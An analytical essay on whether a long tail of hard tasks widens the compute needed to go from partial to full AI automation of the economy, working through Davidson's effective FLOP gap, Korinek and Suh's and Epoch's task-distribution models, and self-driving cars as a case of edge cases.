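# Whether a long tail of hard tasks widens the compute needed to finish automating the economy

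## The compute gap between partial and full automation, and the long-tail argument

Many forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy treat computation, or "compute", as the main input. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data, and larger training runs have so far tended to produce models that can do more kinds of work. According to the long-tail argument, AI that can do all of the economy's work would need far more compute than AI that can do a modest share of it, because a minority of tasks (long unsupervised projects, new research, judgment that nobody has written down, skilled manual work) need vastly more compute than the rest.

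The unit of compute in this debate is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training runs differ so much in size that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a gap of 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

### What the gap measures

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates the compute gap between partial and full automation. Davidson wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to find out how many years would separate AI with a large economic effect from AI that could replace all human cognitive work. It builds on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate the FLOP needed to train human-level AI.

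A raw count of FLOP would mislead, since algorithms improve and later developers get more out of each operation. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, with 2020 as the base year. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves what ten FLOP achieved with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten. For the largest training run in a given year:

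effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Treating better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on hardware is a simplification. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of a draft, argues that better algorithms may help more at larger scale. When the transformer, which underlies today's language models, replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM, its advantage grew with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculates that applying the multiplier from 10^24 FLOP at 10^36 FLOP would understate the gain about 150-fold. This estimate rests on a single change of architecture, but if the pattern is general, the hardest tasks need less physical hardware than a fixed multiplier implies.

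Davidson's effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. He calls the former artificial general intelligence (AGI) and allows that it might be many systems working together. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but he thought that a few one-off successes such as driving could produce 5%, and that the economy might already look transformed at 50%.

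AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and reorganisation of work, and if they could finish within a year of making it a priority. A system that could handle insurance claims only after three years of rebuilding the insurer's records does not qualify. The definition does not require that anyone has adopted the system.

To turn a list of tasks into a percentage, Davidson weights each one by the money people earned while doing it in 2020. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, he gives the weight of a task *T* as

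weight of *T* = (total dollars people earn while doing *T*) ÷ (total dollars people earn)

where a person's earnings from a task are the hours spent on it times the hourly wage. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so 20% of tasks corresponds to something like $10 trillion a year. The weights stay at their 2020 values even when automation makes a task cheap or when new kinds of work appear.

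His "cognitive task" is broader than office work and covers any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the fault, choosing a plan, and deciding second by second what to do next. The gap therefore includes the perception and control behind skilled manual work, but not the robot body that would carry out the movements.

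### Where the estimate of 4 OOMs comes from

Davidson's best guess for the gap is about 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He reached this estimate by weighting several kinds of evidence. The weights below, from 1 to 5, come from the full report, which splits some of the summary's entries in two.

| Evidence | Gap in Davidson's summary | Weight in the full report |
|---|---|---|
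| Compute needed for AGI, and limits of existing AI | under about 9 OOMs | 5 and 3 |
| How AI abilities vary with training compute | about 5 OOMs | 4 (between domains), 3 (within one) |
| How human and animal abilities vary with brain size | about 2 OOMs | 3 (humans), 2 (animals) |
| Difficulty of partly automating a job | smaller gap | 4 |
| Horizon length | over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Overall | about 4 OOMs (1 to 8) | |

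Davidson's median guess is that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The largest run as of July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and he saw no sign that the resulting system was close to automating 20% of cognitive work. The gap therefore had to be smaller than the distance between the two figures, about 11.5 OOMs. (The summary gives 7.5 for the same pair of numbers, apparently by mistake; the full report gives 12.) He also judged that a run 300 times larger, near 10^27 FLOP, would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the upper bound to 9 OOMs. Both bounds depend on the 10^36 estimate, which he describes as highly uncertain.

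The 5 OOMs from scaling are based largely on impressions of two OpenAI language models. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs more, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from a fifth of language tasks to all of them. He also looked at extrapolated benchmark scores, in which AI passes 90% on the first test some 4 or 5 OOMs before it does on the last. He cut this to 3 OOMs to allow for more efficient training, then added 2 back because paid work is more varied than a set of language tests. Those 2 OOMs represent the long-tail intuition, and he offers no measurement to support them.

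Evidence from brain size suggests a much narrower gap. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from IQ 45 to IQ 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times more training data, so it takes about 100 times the compute, a gap of 2 OOMs. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. It also treats ability as a single scale, which suits people better than machines, since a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that a person with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply mentally.

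The difficulty of using partial automation narrows the compute gap. Suppose an AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Someone must then produce that plan, which may cancel out the saving. Davidson gives a toy case with 100 small tasks, in which every larger job needs 90 of them and nobody can usefully automate part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the small tasks in random order, hardly any job changes for a long while, and then nearly all of them change together. This raises the compute needed to reach the 20% mark without changing the compute needed for the hardest task.

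Horizon length, however, is a reason to expect a wider gap. It is how much a model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped, and increasing it from about ten seconds to a month would multiply training compute by more than 10^5.

How to combine these figures is disputed. The reviewer argues that variation within one domain, such as the distance between an amateur and a champion at Go, is weak evidence of the distance between an easy occupation and a hard one. They therefore treat the brain-size comparisons only as lower bounds and would take the largest instead of averaging them. That seems right, and it would push the estimate above 4 OOMs. But the difficulty of partial automation lowers the estimate by an amount that Davidson never quantifies, and the ceiling still applies. The 4 is best read as the middle of a wide range of judgments. Davidson's guess also depends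 on the assumed difficulty of AGI, falling to 2 or 3 OOMs if AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP and rising to 5 or 6 if it needs 10^38 or more.

These figures are based on AI systems from 2022 or earlier, so the impressions of what AI cannot yet do are more outdated than the structure of the estimate.

### The rising tide

Davidson explains the gap with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape and the growing power of computers as a flood. Higher ground represents tasks that are harder for machines, and machines can do the tasks that are under water. In the version Davidson reproduces, arithmetic, chess, driving, science and art are in different parts of the landscape.

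The effective FLOP gap is the increase in training compute needed to go from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily perform all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the gap is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

The compute needed for full automation depends on the hardest task, however small its share of the work, and a single figure of 4 OOMs hides this. Suppose 99% of paid cognitive work can be automated with at most 2 OOMs more compute than the 20% level requires, but the remaining 1% includes one task that needs 8 OOMs more. The gap is then 8 OOMs, although nearly all the work was automated at 2. Davidson usually writes "~100%" or "~all" tasks, and the amount of work that the "~" leaves out could matter more than several lines of his table. His model fixes 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them, and interpolates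 between the two without trying to estimate the requirements of the tasks in between.

The flood metaphor, however, works only if a single quantity determines what AI can do everywhere. It doesn't account for easy tasks that remain unautomated because people have blocked their automation.

### Four premises

Davidson does not set out the long-tail argument as a formal argument, though most of its pieces appear in his report. It needs four claims:

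1. Tasks differ by orders of magnitude in the effective compute AI needs to do them as well as a competent professional.
2. The upper tail of that distribution contains work the economy cannot do without.
3. Compute is what AI lacks for the tail tasks.
4. Progress on easy tasks does not carry the tail with it.

The *Takeoff speeds report* offers some direct evidence that tasks differ greatly in the compute they require. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the early language model GPT-1 had 117 million. Training AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP against 10^19 for GPT-1, a difference of 4 OOMs between models of nearly the same size. Davidson also lists reasons to expect such differences across the economy: people have recorded far more examples of some tasks than of others, some answers are easier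 to check than to produce, and driving demands more reliability than drafting an email. The StarCraft comparison is suggestive at best, since the two systems differ in training method as well as task. If the differences turn out to be small, AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work would need only an OOM or two more compute to do all of it, and full automation would follow soon after partial automation unless something other than compute held it back.

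In Davidson's growth model, tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Once AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half and double the output of each, which doubles total output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half might raise output by a further factor of 4, but no more, because the tasks people still do limit total output. In general, on Davidson's best guess about the strength of this bottleneck, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)^3. The unautomated tasks also take a growing share of spending as the automated ones get cheap, so the 2020 weights may understate how much the tail will matter by the time AI reaches it.

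But the same formula also weakens the argument. At 99% automation, even the lower figure is a hundredfold increase in output, ignoring any shortages of machines and materials. Output can therefore grow enormously while people continue to do the tail tasks, even if those tasks are essential. If customers would give up the tail tasks, or a few specialists could cover them, the calculated gap to 100% would be just as wide, but closing it would matter very little.

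Davidson's framework assumes the claim about compute from the start. He models software and compute as inputs and lists the omission of data and training environments among the framework's limitations. He suggests that a fuller treatment might define a "FLOP-data gap" that developers could cross either with more compute or with more and better data. He adds that the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. The omission affects how to read his estimate, because in a model where only compute and algorithms can improve AI, any task that AI cannot yet do appears to need more of them, even when the real obstacle is that nobody has recorded how practitioners do it or that no one can tell a good result from a bad one.

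If something other than compute is the bottleneck, full automation may come late without needing much more compute. For example, a model of today's size might be able to learn a task from ten years of recordings that do not exist. Making them could take a decade, and a larger training run would help little in the meantime. The same is true of work that the law reserves for licensed people. Forecasters therefore cannot reliably infer the size of the compute gap from the length of the delay, or the reverse. Developers can sometimes use compute to make up for missing data, for instance by generating practice problems or running simulations, but how well this works probably varies a great deal from task to task.

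A hard task seems to require a great deal of compute if one imagines training a system for it from scratch. It may require much less for a model that has already learned language, planning and a good deal about the world from easier tasks. If this learning transfers, the compute used to automate common tasks also covers much of what the long tail requires, and estimates based on separate specialised systems, including AlphaStar, overstate how much more is needed. The long-tail argument therefore holds only if transfer is weak or stops well short of the hardest tasks.

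Besides transfer, early automation helps because AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. In Davidson's simulations, that feedback cuts the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. Unlike transfer, it does this by making effective compute grow faster, without changing the number of OOMs to cross.

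## How the spread of task difficulty sets the compute needed for the last tasks

A gap of 4 OOMs is the distance between the compute at which AI can do a fifth of cognitive work and the compute at which it can do all of it. The long-tail argument is about how the rest of the work is distributed between those two points, which the size of the gap doesn't determine. This distribution can be described by *F*(*C*), the share of tasks (by value) that AI can do as well as a competent professional with effective compute of *C* or less. The tail is the share that remains, 1 − *F*(*C*), when *C* is already large.

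### Tasks in compute space

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds an economic model on such a distribution. Its units are "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the entries in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O\*NET lists teaching as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh split it into planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, reading students' facial expressions and many other computations that a brain carries out. Each atomistic task has a fixed complexity *i*, which they prefer to interpret as the number of FLOP a machine needs to do it. Walking on two legs over uneven ground takes far more FLOP than adding up a spreadsheet.

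At any given time, machines can do every task whose complexity lies below a threshold *I*, the "automation index", and no task above it. The index grows exponentially,

*I* = *I*₀ × e^(*gt*)

at a rate *g* that the model takes as given, in line with Moore's law (the observation that chip performance doubles about every two years). Korinek and Suh count the FLOP for running a task, whereas Davidson's gap concerns training. The two need not rise together, but the mathematics of the tail is the same for both.

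The outcome then depends on the distribution of complexity, which Korinek and Suh call Φ. In the bounded version, some maximum complexity *I*max exists and

Φ(*i*) = log *i* ÷ log *I*max

so automation is complete on the day the index reaches *I*max. They set that day 20 years away in one scenario and 5 in another, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. In the unbounded version, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed curve that economists often use for large fortunes:

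Φ(*i*) = 1 − *i*^(−λ)

Under a Pareto tail, the unautomated share is *i*^(−λ), which shrinks as *i* grows but never reaches zero. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining work by the same factor, so no finite amount of compute automates everything. A forecaster who assumes a Pareto tail therefore has to choose an endpoint other than 100% automation.

Because the index grows exponentially, the unautomated share shrinks at a constant rate of λ*g* a year. Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario starts with 61% of tasks automated and uses a rate of 1% a year. Automation then reaches 90% after about 137 years and 99% after about 367, and each further tenfold cut in the unautomated share takes another 230. If the index doubled every two years, 230 years would amount to roughly 35 OOMs of compute, far outside Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs for the whole gap. The 1% rate produces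 output growth of about 2% a year, similar to the past century's, but it is a poor guide to the compute gap because nobody derived it from the difficulty of actual tasks.

In this model, the thickness of the tail matters more than whether it is infinite. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages eventually collapse to the return on capital if the unautomated share of tasks shrinks faster than about 18% a year, and they rise forever if it shrinks more slowly. Wages therefore eventually collapse when the tail is infinite but thin, just as they do when it is bounded.

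Automating the last tasks can also add little to output. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and the capital stock is fixed. Wages rise until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Past 91%, automating more tasks adds nothing to output until the economy accumulates more capital. By then, so few tasks require people that some workers are already doing tasks machines could do, so freeing more workers relieves no shortage.

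Korinek and Suh also combine the two distributions:

Φ = ω × (bounded) + (1 − ω) × (Pareto)

where ω is the weight on the bounded part. AI then automates a large block of tasks within a few years and leaves an unbounded remainder. Wages collapse at first and recover from about year 9, when capital has become plentiful enough to make labour scarce again. But the reason they give for the remainder is legal or cultural, and elsewhere they suggest that society may choose to keep priests, judges and lawmakers human. This means their complexity scale can include tasks that no amount of compute would automate, and such tasks delay full automation without widening the compute gap.

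### The brain as an upper bound

The case for a bounded distribution starts with the brain, which uses a limited number of operations to complete any task a person does. A machine carrying out an equivalent computation would need limited compute too, so no task that people perform can lie infinitely far along the scale. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, adds that neural networks can in theory approximate any function, given sufficient resources and training data. If AI can solve every computational problem that brains solve, he sees no reason for human labour to keep a special role.

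The research institute Epoch AI estimates this bound in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment and economic growth reinforce each other. It starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Because the brain is highly efficient, Epoch raises this by one or two orders of magnitude, to 10^24 FLOP a year to run AI on the hardest tasks.

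The human brain's finite compute is a good argument against a literally infinite tail, but it barely constrains the compute gap. It limits the compute needed to run a finished system, not the compute needed to find one by training. According to figures that Epoch quotes, a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, while Davidson's median guess for training AGI is 12 orders of magnitude higher, and a finite brain is compatible with either figure as the training requirement.

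The supply of compute may also have a ceiling. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends a growth model in which enough compute eventually automates all essential work, and finds that some physical tasks are never automated if they require infinite compute or if total compute is bounded. Epoch's default ceiling is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year for the whole world, because that much computation would release about 1% as much heat as the Earth gives off. A task that requires a finite amount of compute could therefore still never be automated, if it requires more than the ceiling allows.

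### An even spread: the automation function in GATE

Epoch replaced Davidson's interpolation with a simple explicit formula. If *C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward for extra compute spent when the model runs, the share of tasks that AI can do is

- *f*₀ when *C* is below *T* ÷ 10^Δ
- *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *T* + Δ) ÷ Δ when *C* is between *T* ÷ 10^Δ and *T*
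- 1 when *C* is above *T*

In the formula, *f*₀ is the share already automated at the start, *T* is the compute needed to automate all tasks, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude of compute between when automation begins to rise and when it is complete. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, the automated share is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again.

By default, *f*₀ is 10% and *T* is 10^36.5 FLOP. Users set Δ as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to *T*. That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the default fraction of 0.55 makes Δ about 5.9 OOMs. New automation then begins near 10^30.6 FLOP, and each extra percentage point of automation requires 0.066 OOM, or 16%, more compute.

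The last percentage point also takes 16% more compute. The last task in *GATE* is therefore only slightly harder than the one before it, so there is no long tail. This is the same shape as Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution, and Epoch chose it for tractability. The documentation says that the framework can accommodate any other function and that the evidence for the gap fraction is weak.

A user cannot make only the last tasks harder by adjusting the three parameters. Suppose a user believes the hardest 1% of tasks needs 4 OOMs more compute than the default and raises *T* by that amount. If the fraction stays at 0.55, Δ grows by 2.2 OOMs and the start of new automation moves up by 1.8 OOMs. This delays the easiest tasks and spreads out those in between. Changing the fraction as well can keep the starting point fixed, but the line from there to the hardest tasks remains straight.

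### Three curves with the same 4 OOMs

To see how much the shape matters, suppose that going from 20% to 99% of tasks takes exactly 4 OOMs, and fit three curves to those two points. In the first, tasks lie evenly along the logarithmic scale, as in Epoch's formula. In the second, compute requirements are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The third is Pareto. The number of OOMs needed to go from a share *p* to a larger share *q* is

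- even spread: *b* × (*q* − *p*), with *b* = 4 ÷ 0.79 = 5.06
- lognormal: σ × [*z*(*q*) − *z*(*p*)], with σ = 4 ÷ 3.168 = 1.26
- Pareto: (1 ÷ α) × log₁₀[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)], with α = log₁₀(80) ÷ 4 = 0.48

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left (−0.842 for 20%, 2.326 for 99% and 3.090 for 99.9%). The parameter σ is the spread of the lognormal in OOMs, and a smaller α means a thicker Pareto tail.

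| Cost in OOMs | Even spread | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% to 80% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 80% to 99% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 20% to 100% | 4.05 | no finite value | no finite value |

Under all three distributions, automating 99% of tasks takes 4 orders of magnitude of compute. Automating the next 0.9% takes about 11% more compute if task difficulty is spread evenly, about 9 times more if it is lognormal, and about 130 times more if it is Pareto. People earned around $450 billion a year from that 0.9% of work at 2020 wages.

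The choice of endpoint can therefore matter more than the best guess for the gap. On the Pareto curve, reaching 95% takes 2.5 OOMs and reaching 99.9% takes 6.1. Two forecasters could agree on the difficulty of every task and still report gaps that differ by 3.6 OOMs, because one uses 95% as the endpoint and the other uses 99.9%. On the even curve, the same choice changes the gap by only a quarter of an OOM.

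If task difficulty has a ceiling because brains are finite, full automation needs a finite amount of compute, but the last tasks can still need far more than the rest. For example, if the Pareto curve stops 8 OOMs above the 20% mark, going from 20% to full automation takes 8 OOMs more compute, while reaching 99% still takes 4.

When the total compute needed to reach 99% of tasks is fixed, a heavy tail also means that the earlier stages need less compute. On the Pareto curve, AI gets from 20% to 80% of tasks in 1.3 OOMs, less than half of what the even spread requires. Someone who believes in a long tail and accepts the 4 OOMs should expect most automation to arrive quickly and the rest slowly.

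In Korinek and Suh's model, the effect on wages depends on how fast compute grows. Korinek estimated in 2024 that effective training compute was growing tenfold a year. If their index grew at that rate, the unautomated share of tasks on this Pareto curve would fall by two-thirds a year, and wages would collapse even though automation would never finish. If the index only doubled every two years, the share would fall by about 16% a year, just slow enough for wages to keep rising.

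### Why early automation says little about the tail

The curves in the table differ by more than an OOM at the 50% mark, so data on the first tasks that AI automates could in principle show which curve is right. But those curves share a known value at 99%, which nobody has in advance. A forecaster has to work from the early part of the curve alone.

Suppose AI goes from automating 10% of tasks to 20% with half an OOM more compute, and the three curves are refit to that observation. Going from 20% to 30% then takes 0.50 OOM if task difficulty is spread evenly, 0.36 if it is lognormal and 0.57 if it is Pareto. The largest difference is a factor of 1.6 in compute, which ordinary uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency could easily hide. Going from 20% to 99%, however, takes 4.0, 3.6 and 18.6 OOMs respectively, so the largest difference grows to 15 OOMs.

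Even perfect measurement would not solve this, because the tail need not follow the same formula as the rest of the curve. *GATE* has an optional mode in which the decision-maker starts with several candidate automation functions and discards each one when it no longer fits the automation observed so far. The decision-maker can't rule out any of the functions that match up to the current level of compute, even if they differ beyond it. A mixture like Korinek and Suh's, with an even spread for most tasks and a heavy tail for the last 2%, would look almost exactly like the plain even spread until automation was well advanced.

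Measures of automation are far from perfect. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks automated, and Epoch starts with 10%. In 2023, Davidson thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because the AI market was worth at most $100 billion a year and automating 1% should add about $500 billion to world output. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. Korinek and Suh choose their figure to match labour's share of income, so it reflects every kind of machine. Epoch's figure comes mainly from how much the world spends on computing, and Davidson's from AI alone. We can therefore infer little about the compute requirements in one of these series from a curve fitted to another.

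### Fixed and current weights

Every percentage in the example also depends on the weight given to each task. Davidson uses fixed 2020 weights, and the alternative is to weight tasks by current spending on them. The two weightings diverge as spending shifts toward the unautomated tasks, a shift economists call the Baumol effect.

In models like Korinek and Suh's, spending on a task whose price is *P* is proportional to

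(2020-style weight) × *P*^(1 − ε)

where ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when prices change. They use 0.5 in their main simulations. Suppose AI can do 99% of tasks by the fixed weights, and these tasks have become 100 times cheaper relative to the rest. The last 1% then takes about 9% of all spending. If they have become 10,000 times cheaper, it takes half. Epoch's default corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, which would lower that half to 28%.

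So an economy can be 99% automated by 2020 weights and only half automated by current weights. Early in automation, the same effect would make AI's revenue greatly understate what it can do. If AI takes over 20% of tasks and makes them 100 times cheaper, those tasks end up with about 2.4% of spending.

Fixed weights are better for measuring a compute gap. With current weights, the automated share could fall even as AI improved, because AI's output kept getting cheaper, and the share would no longer depend on compute alone. Current weights are better for judging whether the remaining work matters. The compute needed to automate every task is the same under both.

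### Objections to a fixed list of tasks

All of these curves assume that the list of tasks stays fixed as AI automates them. Davidson acknowledges that new tasks appear over time and that AI will help create them. Some economists expect new tasks to prevent full automation, since earlier technologies destroyed old jobs and created others that nobody had foreseen.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. The occupation was new, but people had long been defining goals, drafting text, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again.

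This works as a defence of the upper bound, because a new job performed by human brains cannot require more than human brains can do, and AI that had mastered every atomistic task could do it from the first day. It works less well for the percentages, because as new jobs appear, demand for judging results may rise and demand for drafting text may fall, which would change the weights even if the list stayed the same. Combining the tasks could also be the hard part. In Korinek and Suh's teaching example, the lecturer must keep track of the plan while doing everything else, and a system that could do each task separately might still fail at that. Korinek and Suh could call this coordination another atomistic task, but the list would then be very hard to check, because any failure could count as a missing item.

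New tasks widen the compute gap only if they need more compute than the hardest existing ones. If they are easier, an AI that can do all the existing tasks can do them too. They may still keep people employed for a time if firms are slow to automate them.

Another objection is that a single ranking of tasks leaves out too much. Epoch lists this among the limitations of its model, which ignores the difference between manual and cognitive work and lets economic incentives change the timing of automation but not its order. But developers choose what to work on, and the reward for automating the tasks AI cannot do grows as spending shifts toward them. Researchers might then find specialised methods or collect data that lower the compute those tasks need. If so, the tail would shorten as AI approached it, and a curve based on today's methods would overstate the compute needed for the last tasks.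 It is hard to say how large this effect could be, since specialised methods may not work for some tasks either.

The length of the tail also depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. If driving is one task, it counts as automated only when AI can handle fog, roadworks and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If each of those situations is a separate task, most driving counts as automated early, and a few rare situations sit far out in the tail. Automating all driving takes the same compute either way, but the curve between 20% and 99% automation has a different shape.

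## Rare cases within a task and hard tasks across the economy

"Long tail" can mean rare situations within one task, known as edge cases, or whole tasks that are much harder than the rest. Either can exist without the other. Most minutes of driving are easy, but a car cannot drive itself until it can also handle the edge cases. An economy made up entirely of taxi drivers would have a long tail of edge cases but no tail of hard tasks, because everyone's work would take the same compute to automate.

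Proving a famous mathematical conjecture is a hard task without edge cases. There is only one statement to prove, failed attempts do little harm, and a single correct proof is enough.

The compute gap measures differences between tasks, so edge cases affect it only if covering them takes compute. Self-driving cars are a good test of this, since companies have worked for more than a decade on the edge cases of a single task.

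### From supervised tests to driverless taxis

Self-driving cars drove well under supervision years before they drove alone. Companies were testing them on public roads in California by 2014, and a 2017 study found that Google's cars, with a person ready to take over, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. Google's project became Waymo, which opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Its driverless total across all cities had passed 200 million miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

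Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities. In those years companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

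These results are good evidence that a system can handle enough of driving's edge cases to drive more safely than the average driver, though they cover only one company on the roads it chose. The crash comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

A single edge case can still end a programme. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

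### What closed the distance

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained 84 models to predict how the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene would move, which is one part of a self-driving system. Their data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Prediction error fell roughly as a power of training compute.

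They then adapted the models to plan the car's own path and ran them through simulated 30-second scenarios. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures also fell as compute rose, but toward a constant level above zero.

To make the best use of compute, developers should scale a driving model's parameters in proportion to compute^0.63 and its training examples in proportion to compute^0.44. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 4.3 times larger and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. At equal compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data relative to its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data shows cars doing ordinary things like going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to learn less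 common manoeuvres.

The reported details imply that the training runs used from about 10^18 FLOP to somewhat above 10^20, which is roughly five orders of magnitude below the largest training run at the start of 2025. The models do not include perception, and Waymo's commercial system may be much larger. Still, these runs give no evidence that handling driving's edge cases requires compute on the scale of the largest language models.

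Data looks scarcer. The 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles, so a situation that arises once every million miles would appear about six times. Collecting a thousand examples would take about a billion miles of driving.

Developers can make up some of this shortage by using compute to simulate traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator in which dangerous events arise from the behaviour of the simulated road users, so nobody has to think of them in advance. Its developers used about 6,000 test episodes to find failures in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. But a simulator helps only with events that its model of traffic can produce, and improving that model may again require data from real roads.

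Sensors and maps also reduce what the model has to learn. In the Waymo experiments, the model received the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the positions of other road users as inputs, so it did not have to work them out from camera images. The published results do not separate the contributions of sensors, maps, data and compute to the finished service, but they make it unlikely that compute alone was enough to get from a good demonstration to a driverless taxi.

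### The cost of added reliability

If failures fall as a power of compute *C*, then

failure rate = *k* × *C*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant and β measures how quickly extra compute removes failures. Cutting the failure rate tenfold requires 10^(1/β) times as much compute, or 1/β OOMs. That is 1 OOM if β is 1, 2 OOMs if β is 0.5, and 4 OOMs if β is 0.25.

In the *TeraSim* tests, Autoware's planning software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Closing that 3.3-OOM gap would take 3.3 OOMs more compute if β is 1, but 13 OOMs more if β is 0.25. The Waymo experiments span only a little over two OOMs of compute, which is too few to establish that failures follow a power law at all, so they can't show which value is realistic.

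Longer jobs require more reliability at each step. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^100, or 37%, of its jobs. To complete 90%, it needs to get 99.9% of steps right, which takes another 1/β OOMs of compute. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system cannot repair them. A system that catches its own errors can succeed with less reliable steps, which is one reason to measure success directly at different task lengths.

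But if the failure rate per step levels off at 0.3%, no amount of compute can raise the success rate on the 100-step job above 74%. Baniodeh and colleagues think the constant in their results comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified inputs. If so, a larger training run on the same data would not remove it.

Crashes caused by other drivers put another floor under the crash rate in real traffic. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the mix of crash types across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12% as often as another vehicle hit them from behind, whereas for human-driven vehicles the two were equally common. Crashes involving no other vehicle also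 made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human-driven ones. The crash rate therefore understates how much these systems have improved at the part of driving they control, and further improvement there may barely lower it.

### How edge cases change the gap

Edge cases add to the compute needed to reach the 20% mark as well as full automation, because AI cannot readily perform even a common task if it fails in situations that the job requires it to handle.

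Suppose AI can do the typical case of an easy task with 10^30 FLOP and the typical case of the hardest task with 10^34. If handling edge cases adds 2 OOMs to the compute each task needs, the gap is still 4 OOMs. If it adds 3 OOMs to the easy task and 1 to the hardest, the gap falls to 2. With the additions reversed, the gap rises to 6.

How much reliability a task needs depends largely on how much harm a mistake can do, which has no fixed relation to the task's difficulty. Most adults can drive, yet one error can kill someone. A mathematician can be wrong a hundred times before finding a proof and do little harm. Surgery is difficult, and mistakes can be deadly. Rare cases are therefore a good reason to expect automation to take more compute overall, but a weak reason to expect a wider gap.

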